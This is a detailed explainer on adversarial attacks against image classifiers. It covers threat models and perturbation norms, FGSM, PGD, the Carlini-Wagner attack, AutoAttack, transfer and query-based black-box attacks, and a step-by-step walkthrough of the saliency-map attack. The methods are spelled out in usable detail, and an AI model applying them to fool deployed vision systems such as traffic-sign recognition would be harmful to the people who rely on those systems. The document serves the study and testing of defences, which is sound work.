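# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers: the saliency-map attack, the camera-sticker attack, and how to test defences

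## What an adversarial example is and how an attacker's powers are specified

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a trained model misclassify it, although a person would still see the original class. The best-studied cases concern image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes such as "stop sign" or "panda". Attackers have fooled these programs by editing a few pixels of an image file, changing every pixel very slightly, putting stickers on road signs, and putting a sheet of printed dots on the camera lens. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls these evasion attacks, in which the attacker manipulates the input to a finished model without changing the model. Tampering with the training data is a separate subject, called poisoning.

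Without the condition about the person, the idea would be trivial. If someone paints a yield symbol onto a stop sign, a classifier should label it "yield", as Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot observe in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (2018). In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues prefer a wider definition that includes any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, even one made from scratch, such as a spam image.

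### From pixels to a label

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, like those in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, reaches the classifier as a list of 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel. The network passes the list through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions and ends with one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest probability. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) writes the label of an input x as C(x).

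Every score depends on every pixel, and for small changes a derivative measures how strongly. Suppose the derivative of the logit for "7" with respect to some pixel is 3. Brightening that pixel by 0.1 then raises the logit by roughly 0.3. The derivatives of one output with respect to all 784 pixels make up its gradient with respect to the input, in effect a map of which pixels push the score up, which push it down, and how hard. Training relies on the same calculus but differentiates with respect to the network's weights, which it adjusts to reduce error. An attacker holds the weights still and adjusts the picture. (The full table of derivatives, for every class and every pixel, is the Jacobian, from which the saliency-map attack picks its pixels.)

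*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the point with a toy network that learned the logical AND of two numbers, each rounded to 0 or 1. At (1, 0.37) the network outputs 0.11, which correctly rounds to 0. Raising the second number to 0.43 should not change the answer, since it still rounds to 0, but the output jumps to 0.95. The derivative spikes in that region and is small where either input is close to 0, so someone who can compute it can find where a small change to the input will have a large effect on the output.

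### The attacker's problem and where it came from

Write x for the original image, r for the perturbation (the change) and t for the wrong class that the attacker wants. The attacker then has to solve this:

minimise ‖r‖, subject to C(x + r) = t, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖ is some measure of the size of the change, and the last condition keeps the result a valid image. An attacker who will accept any wrong class only needs C(x + r) to differ from the correct one. Many papers instead fix a budget ε and look for the r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε that maximises the model's loss (its numerical measure of error). The first version gives a distance for each image, while the second gives the share of images the model still classifies correctly under a given budget, so their results should be compared with care.

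Solving the problem exactly is too hard for most networks of interest, so attacks use approximate searches. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists at the distance it found, but a failed attack proves very little, because a better search might have succeeded. Carlini and Wagner note that attacks give an upper bound on a network's robustness, while a lower bound requires a proof.

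According to NIST, researchers had shown by 2004 that attackers could evade linear spam filters. Two groups independently found the gradient-based form of the attack in 2013. One of them, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), described it in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 by following the gradient until the classifier classified it as a 7, though it only weakly resembled one. They also attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Removing parts of a PDF tends to corrupt it, so they let the attacker only add keywords, and five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade the linear detector. A linear model's gradient is its list of weights, which is the same for every input, so the attack added the keyword with the most useful weight until it reached its cap, then moved to the next.

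Neural networks looked much safer in the same test, but such results deserve suspicion. The networks' scores were nearly flat across large regions, so the gradient search stalled soon after it began. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that also moved each file's features towards those of legitimate files, the attack evaded the networks far more often.

The other group, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and posed the minimisation problem above, measuring perturbation size by Euclidean length. They found close, hard-to-notice adversarial examples for every image they tried on every network they studied. On one small digit-recognition network, perturbations averaging 0.058 per pixel (root mean square) reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise nearly twice as large, at 0.1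 per pixel, caused no errors. The network tolerated changes in most directions but failed in a few, which an optimiser could find but random noise would almost never hit. Testing a classifier on noisy images is therefore a poor way to predict how it will perform against an attacker.

### What the attacker wants and knows

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Papernot and colleagues arranged the first two of these in a taxonomy that later work has largely kept. It has four goals, in rising order of difficulty:

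- lower the model's confidence in its answer;
- make it output any wrong class;
- produce some input, possibly a meaningless pattern of speckles, that the model assigns to a chosen class;
- take a particular input, such as an image of a 0, and make the model assign it to a chosen class, such as 7.

Most later papers distinguish only between untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong class, and targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen one. The success rate of a targeted attack depends on how the target class is chosen, since some classes are much closer to a given image than others. Carlini and Wagner therefore report separate figures for the easiest wrong class, a class picked at random and the hardest class.

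For knowledge, the taxonomy has five levels, from strongest to weakest.

| Level | What the attacker has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and architecture | Layers, weights, training data, training algorithm and loss | Rebuilding the model and studying how it learned |
| Architecture | Layers and trained weights | Computing every gradient exactly |
| Training data | Data from the same source, but nothing about the network | Training a stand-in network and attacking that |
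| Oracle | Outputs for inputs of the attacker's choice | Watching how the output moves as the input changes |
| Samples | Recorded inputs and outputs, with no choice of input | Little, unless the records are very numerous |

The label "architecture" is slightly misleading here because Papernot and colleagues include the weights in it. Their own attack needs only this level of knowledge.

An attacker who has the model's weights and gradients is usually called white-box, and one who has neither is called black-box. NIST reserves "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge, including the training data, and puts those who have the weights but not the data in an intermediate "gray-box" group. This distinction hardly matters for a gradient attack, because the weights are enough to carry it out. Some black-box attackers can see the model's confidence scores, while others see only the final label,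 and a system may limit how many queries they can make.

White-box tests give the attacker a copy of the model's weights. Few real attackers will have one, but NIST justifies these tests as tests against the worst case. Secrecy also protects a model less than defenders might hope. In the PDF experiments, an attacker who trained a stand-in model on only 100 files, labelled by querying the real detector, did almost as well as one with perfect knowledge of the detector.

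### How much the attacker may change

Most papers use one of three measures of size, called norms, each of which reduces a list of changes to one number. The L0 norm, which is not strictly a norm despite its name, counts how many values changed. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change.

Suppose an attacker changes three pixels in a 28 by 28 image by 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The change has an L0 norm of 3, an L2 norm of the square root of 1 + 0.25 + 0.04, or about 1.14, and an L-infinity norm of 1. The table compares this change with two others to an image of the same size.

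| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pixels, by 1, 0.5 and 0.2 | 3 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Every pixel, by 0.04 | 784 | 1.12 | 0.04 |
| A white stroke 20 pixels high on black, moved one pixel sideways | 40 | 6.32 | 1 |

The first two changes are almost equal in L2 but look very different, since one appears as three specks and the other as a faint shift across the whole image. An L0 limit therefore pushes an attacker towards a few strong edits, and an L-infinity limit towards many weak ones. A classifier that withstands one kind of edit may fail against the other.

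Perturbation sizes from different papers can be hard to compare because the papers use different units. Some scale pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, so an L-infinity budget of 10 in one paper is about 0.04 in another. For colour images, an L0 count may refer to pixels or to separate colour values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes, while counting the values separately could give three.

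### One image or many, file or scene

The attacks described so far search for a separate perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is one fixed change v that works on most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) require that v stay within a norm budget and that the label of x + v differ from the label of x for at least a chosen fraction of natural images. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current v fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that would do so, then shrinks v if it exceeds the budget. It repeats these passes until v changes the labels of enough images in the set.

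Computed from 10,000 images with an L-infinity budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, these perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of unseen photographs across six networks. That rate counts changes from the model's original answer, whether or not that answer was correct, so subtracting it from 100% does not give accuracy under attack. Once v has been computed, an attacker can apply it to a new picture with one addition, without a gradient or access to the model. Anything fixed to a camera lens has to be universal in this way, because the attacker cannot know what the camera will photograph.

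Attacks also differ in where they enter the system. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot trace the path in a self-driving car from a traffic sign through a camera, an image file, an array of numbers and class probabilities to the brakes. A digital attacker edits the file or the array and can set each pixel to an exact value. A physical attacker changes the sign, its surroundings or the camera and has to accept whatever pixel values result. A physical perturbation must still work when distance, angle and lighting change, and after distortion by the printer and camera.

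### Where norms break down

Norms are popular largely because they are convenient. If a change is small enough, the tester can assume that the correct label still holds and score thousands of images without having anyone look at them. But norms are a poor measure of how different two images look to people. The shifted stroke in the table looks practically the same as the original, yet its L2 size is more than five times that of the three specks. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which no norm of this family matched what people perceived, and neither did several more elaborate measures. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used such norms in their attacks.

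Norms describe printed objects even less well. A sticker that fills 100 by 100 pixels at five metres fills about 50 by 50 at ten, so its L0 size drops from 10,000 to about 2,500 although the sticker itself hasn't changed. It is also plainly visible, with pixel changes near the maximum, so it exceeds any L-infinity budget meant to keep changes invisible. Norms describe dirt on a lens poorly for a different reason. A speck that close to the camera is far out of focus and spreads into a faint blur over many pixels. It blocks some light and mixes in its own colour, so a dark speck changes a bright sky a lot but a dark road hardly at all, and the norm of the change varies from frame to frame.

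Gilmer and colleagues doubt that norm limits describe any real attacker. They looked for a deployed system where an attacker would need an undetectable change and could not find a convincing one. For example, someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down. They also tested the then-leading defence for MNIST digits, which was built to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. When they allowed attacks that repainted the background but left the digit readable, the defence failed on every image. Their objection is strong against papers that present small-norm robustness as security, but weaker against research that uses small perturbations to study how networks fail. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, defends such research in the same paper.

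Instead of limiting the change with a norm, a threat model can specify what the attacker must preserve. The change may have to be undetectable, or it may only have to keep the content recognisable, as when someone crops a pirated video of a boxing match to evade a copyright filter. The input may only have to look unsuspicious, or carry a payload such as an advertisement. There may also be no restriction, as with a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone. A physical threat model adds limits in physical units. For a camera on a car, it might specify that the attacker wants stop signs classified as any other sign, has the network's weights, may cover up to a twentieth of the lens with translucent dots, cannot touch the sign or the image file, and must succeed in daylight at every distance from five to thirty metres.

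## Changing every pixel slightly, and attacking models whose weights are hidden

Faint changes spread over every pixel can alter a label, and the basic reason applies even to a linear classifier.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose the attacker may move each pixel by at most ε and wants to lower the score. The best plan is to darken by ε every pixel with a positive weight and brighten by ε every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then lowers the score by ε times the absolute size of its weight, so the total shift is

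ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε × m × n,

where n is the number of pixels and m is the mean absolute weight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the attack this way.

An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. With a mean absolute weight of 0.05 and an ε of 0.1, the attack shifts the score by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. If the classifier turns its score into a probability with the logistic function (the two-class version of softmax), a score of 2 means 88% confidence. The attack lowers that score to −1.92, which cuts the confidence to 13%. The real shift would be somewhat smaller, because a pixel that is already black cannot get darker.

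The same arithmetic helps explain why random noise did so little in the tests by Szegedy and colleagues. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.1, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is only about 0.14 when all the weights are equally large. Larger images help the attacker, because doubling the number of pixels, with weights of the same size, would double the attacker's shift but raise the noise's by only about 40%.

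A neural network has no single list of weights, but near any given image its gradient plays the same part. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x),

where the loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, up or down. For a targeted attack, the attacker steps so as to lower the loss for the chosen class instead.

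The method needs only one gradient. With ε at 0.25, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% for a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s. A small neural network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is visible, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits.

FGSM is much weaker when the attacker needs a particular wrong class. Carlini and Wagner tried every step size, and the attack reached a randomly chosen class on 42% of MNIST digits but never the class that was hardest to reach. When they took many small steps instead of one, the attack always succeeded.

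### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The usual many-step version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the main test of robustness. For an L-infinity budget it works as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
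3. Move each pixel by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Return any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit, and any pixel outside the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. Then, if time allows, start again from another random point.

Suppose a pixel's original value is 0.50, the budget is 0.10 and the step is 0.04. If the pixel starts at 0.47 and the gradient stays positive, it goes to 0.51, 0.55 and 0.59. The next step would take it to 0.63, so the projection sets it to 0.60. If the gradient then changes sign, the pixel moves back to 0.56. FGSM cannot make this correction because it uses only the gradient at the starting image.

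A neural network's loss has many separate peaks within the budget, and PGD might stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found peaks that were far apart but almost equally high. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks, and that a network able to resist PGD would therefore resist all such attacks.

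The number of steps still matters. One network was trained on attacked images, a defence called adversarial training, and tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, it classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten percentage points.

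### The closest example: the Carlini and Wagner attack

PGD uses a fixed budget and says little about how small a change would have been enough. The L2 attack by Carlini and Wagner looks for the smallest change. It minimises

‖r‖² + c × f(x + r), where f(x + r) = max(highest other logit − target logit, −κ).

The first term, the size term, keeps the change r small. The second, the margin term, pushes the image into the target class. Suppose the target's logit is 2 and the highest of the others is 5. The margin term is 3, and gradient descent will raise the target's logit and lower the other. With κ at 0, the margin term falls to zero when the two logits are level and stays there once the target is ahead. Only the size term then has any effect, and it pulls the image back towards the original, so the search settles close to the boundary between the classes. A larger κ keeps the margin term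 active until the target leads by κ, which gives a bigger change but a more confident mistake.

The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If c is too small, the image never changes class, and if it is too large, the search crosses the boundary but ends up farther from the original than necessary. Carlini and Wagner find a good value by bisection. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they write each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w, which can take any value.

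Earlier attacks had mostly used cross-entropy instead of the margin term. In the paper's measurements, the gradient of cross-entropy was about one millionth on average at a confidently classified image, but about one half near the boundary. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large near the boundary. The margin term avoids this problem because the logits change almost linearly along the path from the original image to the adversarial example.

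The attack succeeded for every target class tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its L2 changes were often less than half the size of those from earlier methods. It was typically 10 to 100 times slower than those methods, but took no more than a few minutes per image.

### Why testers combine attacks

Each of these attacks can fail on a network that is easy to fool. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a network gives logits of 2, 1 and 0. Multiplying them all by 100 doesn't change any label, but it brings the top probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the difference to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then also becomes zero,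 which leaves PGD with no direction in which to change the image.

Their remedy is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss unaffected by the scale of the logits. It subtracts the highest other logit from the correct class's logit, divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and negates the result. If the correct class has the highest logit, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5, and logits of 200, 100 and 0 give the same value.

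Auto-PGD also adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

AutoAttack, the test they assembled, has four members:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy;
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
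- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the nearest point on the boundary between two classes;
- Square Attack, which makes random changes to square blocks of the image and keeps those that help, using the model's scores but no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four defended CIFAR-10 networks under a budget of about 0.031. Network D is the adversarially trained one from Mądry and colleagues.

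| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Defence's own paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| B | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| C | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| D | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |

Network A would look almost invulnerable if it were tested only with Auto-PGD using cross-entropy, and FAB does not fool network C on any image. The three gradient attacks give nearly the same result on network D, which fits the conjecture that PGD does about as well as any gradient method can, at least where nothing distorts the gradients.

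Under AutoAttack, 48 of 49 networks were less accurate than their defenders had reported, and the other was within 0.03 points of its reported accuracy. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. Because AutoAttack has no settings to tune, a defender cannot weaken it by accident, and results from different papers are comparable. These advantages helped make it the standard test, though Croce and Hein themselves recommended it as a minimum.

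No single attack seems likely to replace such combinations. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) split well-known attacks into components and recombined them into 576 attacks, nearly all new. Which attacks did best depended heavily on the data, the threat model and whether the network had been adversarially trained.

### Why the attacks work

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations blamed extreme non-linearity. Designers favour components that behave linearly because they are easier to train, but many small changes to the pixels then add up, as they do in a linear classifier. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image along the FGSM direction, its logits changed almost linearly with ε, and the image stayed misclassified over a wide range of ε. On this view,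 adversarial examples fill broad regions rather than the scattered pockets that extreme non-linearity would produce.

Local linearity explains why one easily computed step does so much damage, but it doesn't account for every successful attack. When larger perturbations were allowed, Mądry and colleagues found successful ones that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. Local linearity also doesn't explain why training makes a network so sensitive.

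Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed an answer in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They call a pattern in the image a useful feature if it correlates with the correct class, and a robust one if the correlation survives the worst change the budget allows. Some useful features are not robust. They might be faint textures that people never notice but that tend to occur in pictures of cats. Training rewards accuracy alone, so a network will use these features, and an attacker can then add or remove them.

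Their main experiment tested this by training on mislabelled images:

1. Take each CIFAR-10 training image, say a dog, and pick another class at random, say cat.
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat. To a person it is still a dog.
3. Label it "cat" and add it to a new training set.
4. Train a fresh network on the new set, then test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

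To a person, nearly every label in the new set looks wrong. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the second should do little better than guessing, which gives 10%. It scored 63.3%, against 95.3% after normal training. With random labels, however, a little visible information about the target class can leak into the perturbed images. In a harsher version that controls for this, every class had a fixed wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, were labelled as horses. A network that learned from the visible animal would then get ordinary dogs wrong, yet the new network still scored 43.7%.

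The experiment shows that perturbations can carry real information about the classes, but not that all do. Preetum Nakkiran objected in 2019 that an attacker can make adversarial examples that fool one network and no others. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both tests in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Their version of the relabelling experiment gave 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. They then added a term to the attack so that other networks, trained the same way from different random starts, still gave the correct label. Training on these examples, which they call bugs, gave only 11.3% and 7.8%.

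How common bugs are depends on the budget. Crawford and colleagues counted an adversarial example as a likely bug if it barely changed the outputs of the other networks. By their loosest threshold, bugs made up 39.6% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 3 on the 0-to-255 scale, but 0.2% at 8, the usual budget in CIFAR-10 tests. The explanation by features therefore holds up well at the budgets most robustness tests use. Bugs are also fragile. Small random rotations, crops and colour changes returned about 86% of them to the correct label, while about 95% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label.

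A related claim has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set from the features a robust network used, and reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust network. In the replication, such a network kept 42.2% accuracy at a budget of 3 but only 2.0% at 8, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues say that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took this kind of gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough for robustness. They disagree because they found the new network had gone back to using fragile features, which the supposedly robust images still contained.

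### Attacking without the weights: transfer

An attacker without the model's weights can attack a stand-in network, usually called a substitute, and then submit the resulting adversarial examples to the real model, as in the PDF experiments. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples*, point out that this method can be used against commercial image-recognition services, whose customers see only outputs.

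Both explanations of adversarial examples predict that some will transfer. If networks trained on the same task learn similar weights, or rely on the same fragile features, an image that fools one will often fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier on images made to fool a neural network. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on their relabelled images. The original attack most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

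An adversarial example is more likely to fool a second model if it makes the first model more confident in its mistake. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and attacked one of them. As they raised κ, which sets how confident the mistake must be, from 0 to 20, the share of examples that also fooled the other network climbed steadily to nearly 100%.

The substitute also has to resemble its target in how it was trained. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 87.3% accurate without attack and 45.8% accurate under their strongest white-box attack. Images made on a separately trained copy of the network lowered its accuracy to 64.2%, while images made on a network of the same design but without adversarial training left it at 85.6% or more. A weak transfer attack can therefore make a defence look much better than it is.

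These results come from small classifiers and substitute models trained on much the same data. They don't measure how often the attacks would succeed against a large commercial vision-language model (one that takes both pictures and text) whose training data and design the attacker doesn't know.

### Attacking without the weights: queries

The other black-box route is to query the real model. If the model returns scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient one pixel at a time by changing each pixel slightly and measuring how the score changes. A single gradient takes 785 queries for an MNIST digit, including one for the unchanged image, and more than 268,000 for a 299-by-299-pixel colour photograph, because each pixel has three colour values.

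Random search needs far fewer queries. Square Attack, as Croce and Hein ran it, used at most 5,000 queries per image and cut the accuracy of network D from 87.1% to 53.1%. It beat every gradient attack on network C, and equalled or beat them on all nine MNIST networks in their study. Similar searches can find attacks that change only a few pixels. Hiding the weights therefore gives little protection if the system returns its scores and allows thousands of queries.

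The search is harder when the system returns only a label, because most small changes to the image leave the label unchanged. A limit on queries also makes it harder, and the operator may notice thousands of near-identical images. A transfer attack avoids these problems because the attacker searches on the substitute model and may need to submit only one image to the real system.

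## The saliency-map attack step by step

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues released in 2015, is designed for an attacker who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. It uses derivatives to find the pixels that matter most. A saliency map rates every pixel by its influence on a classifier's output. Researchers had used such maps to see what a network responds to, and Papernot and colleagues adapted them to choose which pixels to attack.

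### Two inputs and one output

In their toy network for logical AND, raising the second input from 0.37 to 0.43 raises the output from 0.11 to 0.95, an average slope of 14. The network learned from 1,000 examples of the four exact cases: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Those examples don't specify where between 0 and 1 the output should switch. The network switches near 0.4 and the rounding rule at 0.5, so the adversarial example, with a second input of 0.43, falls between the two.

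The network is small enough for its derivative to fit on one line. It has two hidden neurons and one output neuron. Each adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Where that function's output is h, its slope is h × (1 − h). The chain rule then gives the derivative of the output F with respect to the second input:

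∂F/∂x₂ = F(1 − F) × [v₁ × h₁(1 − h₁) × u₁ + v₂ × h₂(1 − h₂) × u₂].

Here h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the hidden neurons, u₁ and u₂ are those neurons' weights on the second input, and v₁ and v₂ are the output neuron's weights on h₁ and h₂. Each term in the brackets corresponds to one path from the second input to the output. The factor F(1 − F) is 0.25 when the output is 0.5, but about 0.01 when the output is 0.01 or 0.99. The derivative therefore tends to be largest when the output is near 0.5, which is also where a small change to the input can change the predicted class.

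### The Jacobian of a larger network

A classifier for MNIST digits has 784 inputs and ten outputs, so its Jacobian holds 7,840 derivatives. Papernot and colleagues call this table the forward derivative because they compute it from the input towards the output. For a given pixel, the calculation goes as follows:

1. For each neuron in the first layer, multiply its weight on the pixel by the slope of its activation function (the non-linear function it applies to its weighted sum).
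2. For each neuron in the next layer, multiply the derivatives from step 1 by the neuron's weights on them, add up the results, and multiply the total by the slope of the neuron's own activation function.
3. Repeat step 2 for every later layer up to the output.

Suppose two first-layer neurons have weights of 2 and −1 on a pixel, and their activation functions have slopes of 0.25 and 0.2. Their derivatives with respect to the pixel are 0.5 and −0.2. For a neuron in the next layer with weights of 4 and 3 on their outputs, the weighted sum of these derivatives is 4 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 1.4. If that neuron's slope is 0.25, its derivative is 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.35, so brightening the pixel by 0.1 raises its output by about 0.035.

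This works for any network without loops that has differentiable activation functions, which ordinary training already requires. Ten backward passes, one for each class, would produce the same table.

FGSM and PGD use the gradient of the loss, which gives one number per pixel. The Jacobian gives ten, one for each class, so the attacker can see how changing a pixel affects the target class separately from the others.

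Papernot and colleagues take the derivatives of the logits and leave out the softmax step, which they found made the derivatives extreme and the saliency maps less accurate. Softmax probabilities also always add up to 1, so any gain for the target equals the combined loss of the other classes, and checking that combined change would add nothing to checking the target. Logits can all rise together, so the attack has to check both.

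### Scoring a pixel

Let aᵢ be the derivative of the target's logit with respect to pixel i, and let bᵢ be the sum of the derivatives of the other nine logits. If the attacker plans to brighten pixels, the saliency score is

S(i) = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0; otherwise S(i) = aᵢ × |bᵢ|.

The first condition rejects a pixel that would lower the target's logit, and the second rejects one that would raise the other logits taken together. If the attacker plans to darken pixels, every effect changes sign, and so do the conditions:

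S(i) = 0 if aᵢ > 0 or bᵢ < 0; otherwise S(i) = |aᵢ| × bᵢ.

Multiplying the two effects favours pixels for which both are strong. A pixel with a = 3 and b = −3 scores 9, while one with a = 6 and b = −0.5 scores 3. Adding the sizes of the effects would instead put the second pixel slightly ahead.

The score gives the nine other classes equal weight, although usually only one or two of them keep the image from being classified as the target. A pixel can therefore score well because changing it lowers the outputs for classes that were already unlikely. Some later variants correct this.

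### Why the attack picks pairs

Few single pixels pass both tests. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, note that the sum over the other classes often rules a pixel out. The attack therefore scores pixels in pairs. It adds the two a values and the two b values separately, then applies the same tests to the totals, so one pixel can make up for the other's shortfall on a test.

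Pixels A and B in the table are from Papernot and colleagues' example. C and D are invented to show how the choice works.

| Pixel | Effect on target (a) | Effect on other classes (b) | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| C | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Pixel A strongly raises the target class's output but also very slightly raises the other classes' outputs, so it scores zero. Pixel B strongly lowers the other classes' outputs but also slightly lowers the target's, so it scores zero too. Together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, for a score of 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55. The next best pair, B and C, scores 1.5 × 7 = 10.5. An attack limited to single pixels would have to choose C.

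An MNIST image has 306,936 possible pairs of pixels. Once the Jacobian has been computed, scoring each pair takes only two additions and a multiplication. Larger groups could compensate for more flaws in individual pixels, but the search would have to go through about 80 million triples at every step.

### The whole loop

The attacker supplies an image, a target class and a limit on how many pixels may change. The brightening version then runs like this:

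1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still available, and pick the pair with the highest score.
3. Set both pixels to 1, which is pure white.
4. Remove both from the list of available pixels, since they cannot get any brighter.
5. Classify the new image. Stop if the label is the target class, if the limit has been reached or if no pixels are left. Otherwise return to step 1.

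Papernot and colleagues set the limit at 14.5% of the image's 784 pixels. The attack changes two pixels per round, so it can run for at most 56 rounds (784 × 0.145 / 2 = 56.84, rounded down) and change at most 112 pixels, or 14.29% of the image.

The attack must repeat step 1 each time because a derivative describes only small changes, while the attack may move a pixel all the way from 0 to 1. In the toy network, the slope changes sharply within a few hundredths. A pair of pixels that looked good may turn out to have little effect, and the attack never undoes the change. The final set of pixels therefore works but may not be the smallest possible, and some later few-pixel attacks do find smaller sets.

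The method is also quick. Papernot and colleagues made each adversarial example in less than a second on a machine with a graphics processor. Combey, Loison and colleagues report in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) that a public implementation made nine examples in two seconds on a laptop.

### Results on handwritten digits

The network under attack was a version of LeNet, an early design for reading digits. It had two convolutional layers, which detect small patterns across the image, followed by a layer of 500 neurons and ten outputs. It classified 99.41% of the MNIST test digits correctly.

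Papernot and colleagues first took one digit of each class and tried to get it classified as each of the other nine, with no limit on the number of pixels changed. All 90 attempts succeeded. The easiest required changing only two pixels and the hardest 108. When they started the attack from a completely black image, the white pixels it added formed a digit that a person could recognise for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, so the pixels it selects are related to the shape of the target.

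The main test used 10,000 digits from each of the training, validation and test sets, with one attack on each digit for every wrong class. Of these 270,000 attempts, 97.10% succeeded within the 14.5% limit. The successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784. The success rate was nearly the same for digits the network had trained on as for new ones, and raising the limit hardly increased it.

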